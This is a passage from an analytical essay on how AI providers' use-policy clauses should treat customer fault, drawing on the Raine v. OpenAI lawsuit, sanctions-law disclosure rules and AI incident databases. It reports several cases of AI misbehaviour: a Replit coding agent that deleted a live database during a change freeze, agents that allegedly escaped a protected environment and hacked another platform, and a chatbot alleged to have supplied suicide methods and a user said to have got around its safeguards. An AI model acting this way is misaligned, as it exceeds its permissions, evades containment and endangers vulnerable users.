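The contract should address the two questions in separate sentences. The first would state that the customer is in breach if its agent does anything the policy forbids, "whatever the customer intended, knew or should have known". The second would bind the provider to the scale. If the contract had only the first sentence, the agency would depend on the provider's goodwill.

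The scale should also cover financial liability. Many terms require a customer to compensate the provider for losses from a breach, so a travel agency could keep its account and still be ruined if the provider passed on a claim from the ferry company. A customer that took reasonable care could be exempt from this liability.

A graded response still requires someone to judge the customer's state of mind, which remains hard to prove, but it changes the incentives. Under a clause limited to intentional misuse, the agency does best by saying little and letting the provider search for evidence. Under a graded response, it has a reason to hand over its instructions and test records, because they could turn a suspension into an agreed fix.

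### Raine v. OpenAI

A no-fault breach seems least fair when the person in breach was also the one harmed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *Complaint* includes claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. His parents allege that it later gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but that the company did nothing.

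In its response, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that the harm was due "in whole or in part" to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in Futurism). The company relied on its policies against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*), and argued that he had broken the terms by getting around its safeguards (*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). The family's lawyer answered that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

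The breach of terms was only one part of OpenAI's defence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) expresses sympathy to the family and says the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats. The company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

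The long list of kinds of misuse also has a procedural reason. A defendant in an American civil case generally has to raise its defences in its answer or risk losing them. If a user did get around a safeguard, a court deciding whether the product was defective needs to know that the safeguard existed.

But the breach of terms adds little to those facts. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that forbids using its chatbot for suicide has plainly foreseen that some people will try. On this point, the ban is therefore better evidence for the family than for OpenAI.

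Less extraordinary misuse can still reduce damages in proportion to the user's fault. But breaching a no-fault term doesn't show that the user was at fault, because the term applies either way. The court would have to ask what care it could expect from a boy of Adam's age and experience in his situation, whether or not the terms mentioned suicide. The terms also may not have bound him, since minors in California can usually cancel their contracts.

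The family relies on a no-fault standard too. To win on strict product liability, they would have to show that ChatGPT was defective and caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law would not apply. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. But in a similar case against Character.AI, a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains.

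In February 2026, the San Francisco court brought together 12 cases against OpenAI. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out much of what happened.

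### Vulnerable users

A clause without a mental element can put a vulnerable user in breach, at least technically. Anthropic forbids using its products to promote or facilitate suicide, and gives "soliciting methods" as an example. Someone in despair who asks about suicide methods fits that example. The ban on promoting eating disorders similarly covers "requesting methods for restriction", so a teenager with anorexia could breach it with one question.

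Adding the word "intentionally" wouldn't protect either person, because both asked on purpose and knew what they were asking. Fault terms separate deliberate acts from accidents. The problem is that the clause treats the person at risk the same as someone who puts others at risk.

The Model Penal Code has a better solution. Under section 2.06(6), the victim of an offence is generally not an accomplice to it, even if the victim's conduct helped it happen. A provider could likewise forbid encouraging or helping *another person* to commit suicide, and state that users who ask about harming themselves are not in breach.

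The provider would lose very little by this. It could still withhold the information, direct the user to a crisis line and, for a teenager, alert a parent, as OpenAI's parental controls now do. None of these steps requires a violation. If a provider might want to close the account of someone who keeps getting around its safeguards, it can reserve the right to restrict a service for the user's own safety without accusing the user of a violation.

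A company in OpenAI's position could no longer argue in court that the user had broken its rules, but it could still show the jury everything the user typed and everything the chatbot answered. Accusing the user is the part of the defense most likely to hurt a grieving family, and it is also the least likely to help the jury decide what caused the death.

### Selective enforcement

If blameless acts count as breaches, almost every large customer will be in breach at some point, and the provider can choose which ones to punish. It might ban a travel agency that criticised it in the press while ignoring the same kind of breach by an airline that spends far more on its services.

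An intent requirement reduces the number of customers exposed to this danger but doesn't remove it, since providers can often act on suspicion anyway. A published scale gives the agency a standard to cite in an appeal. Publishing anonymised decisions would help more, because the agency could then show that others had received only a warning. OFAC publishes its penalties and settlements and explains how it reached each amount.

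The Raines' allegations suggest another kind of selective enforcement. If they are right, OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's messages for months, and the company relied on his breach only after his parents sued. OpenAI may be able to show that it did respond, since the chatbot kept urging him to seek help. But a provider shouldn't be able to ignore a breach while the customer is using the service and then bring it up in court. A contract could prevent this by barring the provider from relying on any breach it has known about for more than 30 days without acting. Under most online terms, however, a delay in enforcing a rule doesn't waive it.

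### Reporting and safe harbours

A no-fault rule can also discourage customers from reporting problems. If the agency tells the provider about the ferry login, it admits a breach and cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful, whereas the provider may never notice if the agency says nothing.

Sanctions law deals with this through the discount for voluntary disclosure. In the 2008 interim version of its guidelines, OFAC described the lower penalty as "an incentive" for companies to come forward. The size of the discount matters. A software company that cares only about money will compare a certain $4,000 with a possible $10,000, so it will report the Tehran sale only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40%:

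$4,000 ÷ $10,000 = 40%

In an egregious case the figure is 50%. Real companies also worry about their reputation and about prosecution for a cover-up, so they should be more willing to report than this suggests.

In a use clause, the right penalty discount for reporting a breach depends on how much the provider can see. If the agency uses a hosted model and the provider keeps logs, the chance of discovery may be high enough for a modest discount to work. If the agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer will almost never find out about a breach, and even a 90% discount may not persuade the agency to report it. The contract should then offer a safe harbour, a promise that a careful customer who reports promptly will face no penalty.

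OFAC doesn't give credit for a disclosure if it or another government agency already knew about the violation, or if the report is materially incomplete. A provider could set similar conditions, requiring the agency to stop the agent, report the login within three working days of discovering it, and include the relevant logs. The safe harbour should cover each fault only once, or a customer could keep reporting the same fault without fixing it. It should also limit only what the provider can do, since the ferry company never signed the contract and can still sue.

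### Accidents that care would not prevent

Some accidents will happen however careful the customer is. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. The plaintiffs are nonprofits that want a court to restrain AI companies, and they chose their examples to support that aim. But if a leading developer can't always contain its own agents, a travel agency can hardly guarantee how a rented agent will behave.

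The usual reply is that liability without fault gives people a reason to do a risky activity less often as well as carefully. Suppose one fare check in 10,000 ends in an unauthorised login despite every reasonable precaution. An agency that checks fares 1,000 times a month can expect one such login every ten months, and one that checks 100,000 times a month can expect ten a month. Neither agency is ever in breach under a negligence standard, but a no-fault standard puts the second in breach ten times a month and gives it a reason to ask whether it needs to check fares so often.

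This reply works only if a breach has consequences, and a provider that responds to every blameless breach with a friendly email removes most of the pressure to prevent breaches. It could restore some by requiring the agency to pay the ferry company's costs, such as those of changing passwords and checking its systems, while letting the agency keep its account. That is reasonable for a large business that can insure itself, but harder to justify for a small agency if the model is the real cause.

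In that situation the provider should pay. A no-fault rule still helps the provider, because it requires customers to treat the login as a breach and, with a safe harbour, gives them a reason to report it. One report looks like bad luck, but if ten agencies report the same thing in a month, the provider can see that its model tends to search for leaked passwords, which no agency could have discovered alone.

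## Which recorded AI harms each standard would reach

The amount of AI harm a clause misses by requiring intent depends partly on how often that harm is deliberate. Several databases record intent, but the share recorded as deliberate ranges from 4% to about half, mainly because the databases measure different things and cover different events.

### Risks that people have described

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that researchers, companies and governments have written about, whether or not they have happened. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and found enough detail to sort 1,480 of them by cause. They labelled 35% intentional and 35% unintentional. For most of the rest, the original document did not make the intent clear.

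"Intentional" here means that the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This definition is wider than purpose and would include the clinic outage that the security company foresaw but didn't want. "Unintentional" covers everything from recklessness to pure accident.

One reviewer coded each risk based on how its source presented it, and consulted the rest of the team on some. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside the team would choose the same labels. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, and a risk described in ten documents can appear ten times. The percentages therefore reflect what people write about and don't measure the harm AI does.

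### Incidents that happened

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects reports of actual harm and near misses, mostly from the press. An automated tool has applied MIT's categories to many of its entries, and the database's summary of these classifications lists 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones (42%) and 12 others. MIT's own tracker covers the full dataset, and MIT says "about half" of the incidents are intentional. The share may be higher because the tool changed or because the tracker includes newer incidents, as deepfake videos are now the most common purpose of the AI systems involved.

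In early work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), human annotators classified 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and four as "deliberate or expected", according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* summary.

| Labels | What they cover | Intentional | Unintentional | Unclear or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | 1,480 described risks | 35% | 35% | about 30% |
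| AI Incident Database, MIT categories | 988 incidents | 42% | 57% | 1% |
| MIT tracker | full incident dataset | about half | not stated | not stated |
| AI Incident Database, early CSET categories | 100 incidents | 4% | 72% | 24% |

CSET's early annotators asked whether the system had behaved as the people responsible for it expected, not whether anyone wanted the harm. Its later scheme comes closer to recording purpose, since the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* field list includes the question of whether someone "intentionally developed or deployed" the AI to perform the harm. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* leave out the answers on intent. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so its annotations don't cover 2025 or 2026.

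None of these labels identifies whose intention counts. Under MIT's categories, the database lists a human as the main cause of 281 incidents and something other than a human or an AI as the cause of eight. Even if all of those were intentional, at least 127 intentional incidents would have an AI as their main cause:

416 − 281 − 8 = 127

A use clause usually depends on the customer's state of mind. An intent clause would therefore miss an incident like the payroll theft, because the thief intended it but the company did not.

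### How far the coders agreed

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed the result. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement between annotators could be reduced but not removed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

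MIT says its language model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It has not yet published the study behind this claim, so the level of agreement is unknown. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), an earlier account of the tool, estimates from spot checks that about 20% of the tool's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points, but it gives no error rate for intent.

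Coders probably find intent harder to judge than harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents, coders who labeled a sample of 150 had acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on how the system had failed. A news report usually describes the injury, but the reasons for it may be in emails that no journalist has seen.

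Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, classified a random sample of 200 incidents and found that most came from unintentional mechanisms. AI errors, malfunctions or bias played a part in 89 of the incidents. She treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, which is fair to the people involved but raises the unintentional share. She calls intentionality a spectrum, with negligence and "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm" in the middle. The databases don't separate these states of mind, so we can't tell from their totals how many more incidents a recklessness or negligence clause would reach.

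### Eight incidents and five thresholds

The comparison below assumes, for each incident, a clause that forbids causing the harm and applies its threshold to the harm itself. The actual contracts may differ. "Intention" here means only purpose, and "knowledge" includes willful blindness. The incidents are a varied selection, not a random sample, so the column totals aren't estimates of how common such cases are.

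| Incident | Whose state of mind | Intention | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion using Claude, 2025 | the criminal | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fake messages from the US secretary of state, 2025 | the impostor | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sexual images made with Grok, 2026 | xAI | probably not | arguable | probably | probably | yes |
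| Invented court citations, 2025 | the lawyers | no | probably not | probably | yes | yes |
| Deleted company database, 2025 | Replit | no | no | unclear | probably | yes |
| Bag of crisps mistaken for a gun, 2025 | the school district | no | no | probably not | probably | yes |
| Minab school strike, 2026 | the officials who planned it | no evidence | unclear | unclear | unclear | yes, if AI contributed |
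| Hiring software accused of age bias, 2025 | Workday | no evidence | unclear | unclear | unclear | yes, if the allegation is true |

**Intention** covers the two cases in which someone wanted the harm. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded ransoms, some of which exceeded $500,000. The thefts and threats were steps in the plan, so the criminal intended them.

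An impostor used AI-generated voice and text messages to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The targets included three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that The Washington Post reported on in July 2025. The impostor plainly meant to deceive them. But the cable didn't identify the impostor, and a provider can't tell whose account to close without knowing which AI tool was involved.

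A **knowledge** standard would arguably also reach the Grok images. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Those users acted on purpose, as did the South Carolina man whom xAI later sued, if xAI's allegations are true. It is harder to say what xAI knew. xAI ran both the model and the service, so it was not another provider's customer, but a company that built the same service on a rented model would be one.

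On 9 January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Five days later, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. xAI apparently knew by 9 January how people were using the tool, and still left it available to subscribers. No public evidence shows that xAI wanted the images, but a court that treats virtually certain results as intended might put this case in the first column too.

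The doubtful cases at this step depend on how specific the knowledge must be. xAI could say that it knew some users would abuse the tool but not which ones, or that it honestly believed payment would deter abusers. Its internal messages and usage figures for those five days would help settle this.

A **recklessness** standard would probably also reach invented legal citations. In a federal case in California against the insurer State Farm, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm. They used it in a brief without knowing that AI had produced it, and nobody checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

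The special master, a retired judge supervising part of the case, questioned two citations. The lawyers removed those two and filed a new version that still contained other AI-generated errors. In May 2025, he found their collective conduct "tantamount to bad faith" and ordered their firms to pay about $31,100.

The first brief might have been merely negligent, at least for the colleagues who didn't know about the AI tools. The second is better evidence of recklessness, because the lawyers had received a warning. It is unclear whether the people who made the corrections realised that the other citations came from the same source. Doubtful cases between negligence and recklessness usually depend on whether a warning reached the person who went ahead.

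In the Minab case, the main gap in the facts is whether a warning about the school reached the planners. If they read one and attacked without checking, they were at least reckless. If none reached them, they may have been negligent or blameless, and someone else may have been at fault for not passing it on.

A **negligence** standard would probably also reach the deleted database and the false gun alert. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. During a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. Replit then began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. A careful company would probably have done this before letting an agent delete data. If Replit already knew of similar deletions, it may have been reckless.

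In October 2025, an AI camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a teenager's bag of crisps for a gun. Security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer. Other officers arrived and handcuffed the teenager at gunpoint. The system's mistake alone doesn't show negligence, since the human review caught it. The weakness was in how the district communicated the cancellation. If one person failed to follow a sound procedure, the district might have a defence, depending on whether the clause holds it responsible for that person's lapse.

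A negligence clause leads to disputes over what a reasonable customer would have done, and these often depend on test records. Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, alleges that Workday's screening software disadvantages older people. Workday denies discrimination. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. The missing facts are how often the software rejected older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, and what Workday's own tests showed. Even a knowledge clause might apply if Workday saw an unjustified gap and did nothing, but only a no-fault clause would apply if it tested carefully and found none.

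A **no-fault** standard would also reach any remaining harm, including harm where the customer did nothing wrong. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent, in capital letters, not to make changes. Under a clause that makes customers responsible for whatever their agents do, he might be in breach for the loss of his own data. He is an imperfect example of a blameless customer, because he had kept using the agent after it invented data earlier in the project.

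At this last step, a provider doesn't have to establish what anyone intended, but it still has to find out what its model did, so most doubtful cases concern causation. At Minab, someone would have to show that the AI system contributed to the choice of target. In Workday's case, an employer's own requirements might explain why older applicants did worse.

### From counts to risk

The databases invite a simple argument for thresholds below intention:

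1. Most AI harms are unintended.
2. An intent clause covers only intended harms.
3. An intent clause therefore misses most of the risk from AI.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. The MIT tracker's share is close to half, and all the figures come from incidents that someone chose to report. An editor of the AI Incident Database told TIME that reporting on AI harm worldwide is "a fraction of the lived realities". Hoffmann thinks the press favours dramatic misuse over duller problems, such as a scheduling program that gives staff unpredictable hours. That would make the true unintended share higher than the recorded one. But a convincing scam can also go unrecorded, because the victim may never learn that the voice on the phone was artificial.

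The number of incidents depends on how people count them. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one model's harm to many people is one incident or many. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. A database could record all of those images as one entry and a single false citation as another.

The second premise is roughly true, though an intent clause also misses harms that only an outsider intended, like the payroll theft.

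The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because counting incidents ignores their severity. In CSET's early set, annotators rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and six severe, and could not rate another 16. A few serious incidents can do more harm than all the rest. If, hypothetically, a provider's customers caused 60 accidents a year costing $10,000 each and 40 deliberate harms costing $200,000 each, accidents would be most of the incidents but only $600,000 of the $8.6 million total cost.

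Accidents: 60 × $10,000 = $600,000

Deliberate harms: 40 × $200,000 = $8,000,000

Most of the harms are unintended, but an intent clause covers 93% of the losses. This is a serious possibility for AI, because people who want to hurt others can choose the most damaging method and keep trying until it works. Someone who uses a model to help build a biological weapon might do more harm than all careless customers combined.

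However, weighing harms by severity doesn't always favour intent clauses. One more accident costing $50 million would cut the deliberate share of the losses from 93% to 14%. The Minab strike was also a grave harm, and nothing public suggests that anyone meant to hit a school. Many unintended harms are too gradual for the databases to capture. The severity scale in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates individual incidents, so it misses harms such as job losses that build up across many events.

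A clause also reduces risk only if it changes what people do. It can deter a customer in advance, or someone can detect a breach and stop the next one. The benefit is therefore

loss prevented = loss the clause covers × share of that loss it prevents

People who plan crimes hide them, open new accounts and already risk prison, so another promise in a contract may not deter them. Careless customers usually don't want the harm and may fix the problem after one warning. Suppose a clause prevents 5% of the deliberate losses in the example and half of the accidental ones, leaving out the $50 million accident:

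Deliberate harms: $8,000,000 × 0.05 = $400,000

Accidents: $600,000 × 0.5 = $300,000

In that case, an intent clause covers 93% of the losses but provides 57% of the protection that a wider clause would. If the wider clause prevented only 1% of the accidental losses, it would prevent just $6,000 more in losses than the intent clause. We can't tell which estimate is closer because no database records what happened after a provider issued a warning or closed an account.

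Anthropic found the extortion campaign and closed the accounts, but no provider is publicly known to have identified the Rubio impostor. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were technical failures that the operators wanted to find. A provider that relies on automated monitoring to find misuse may miss a larger share, since some users are trying to hide it and many victims don't know which company's model harmed them.
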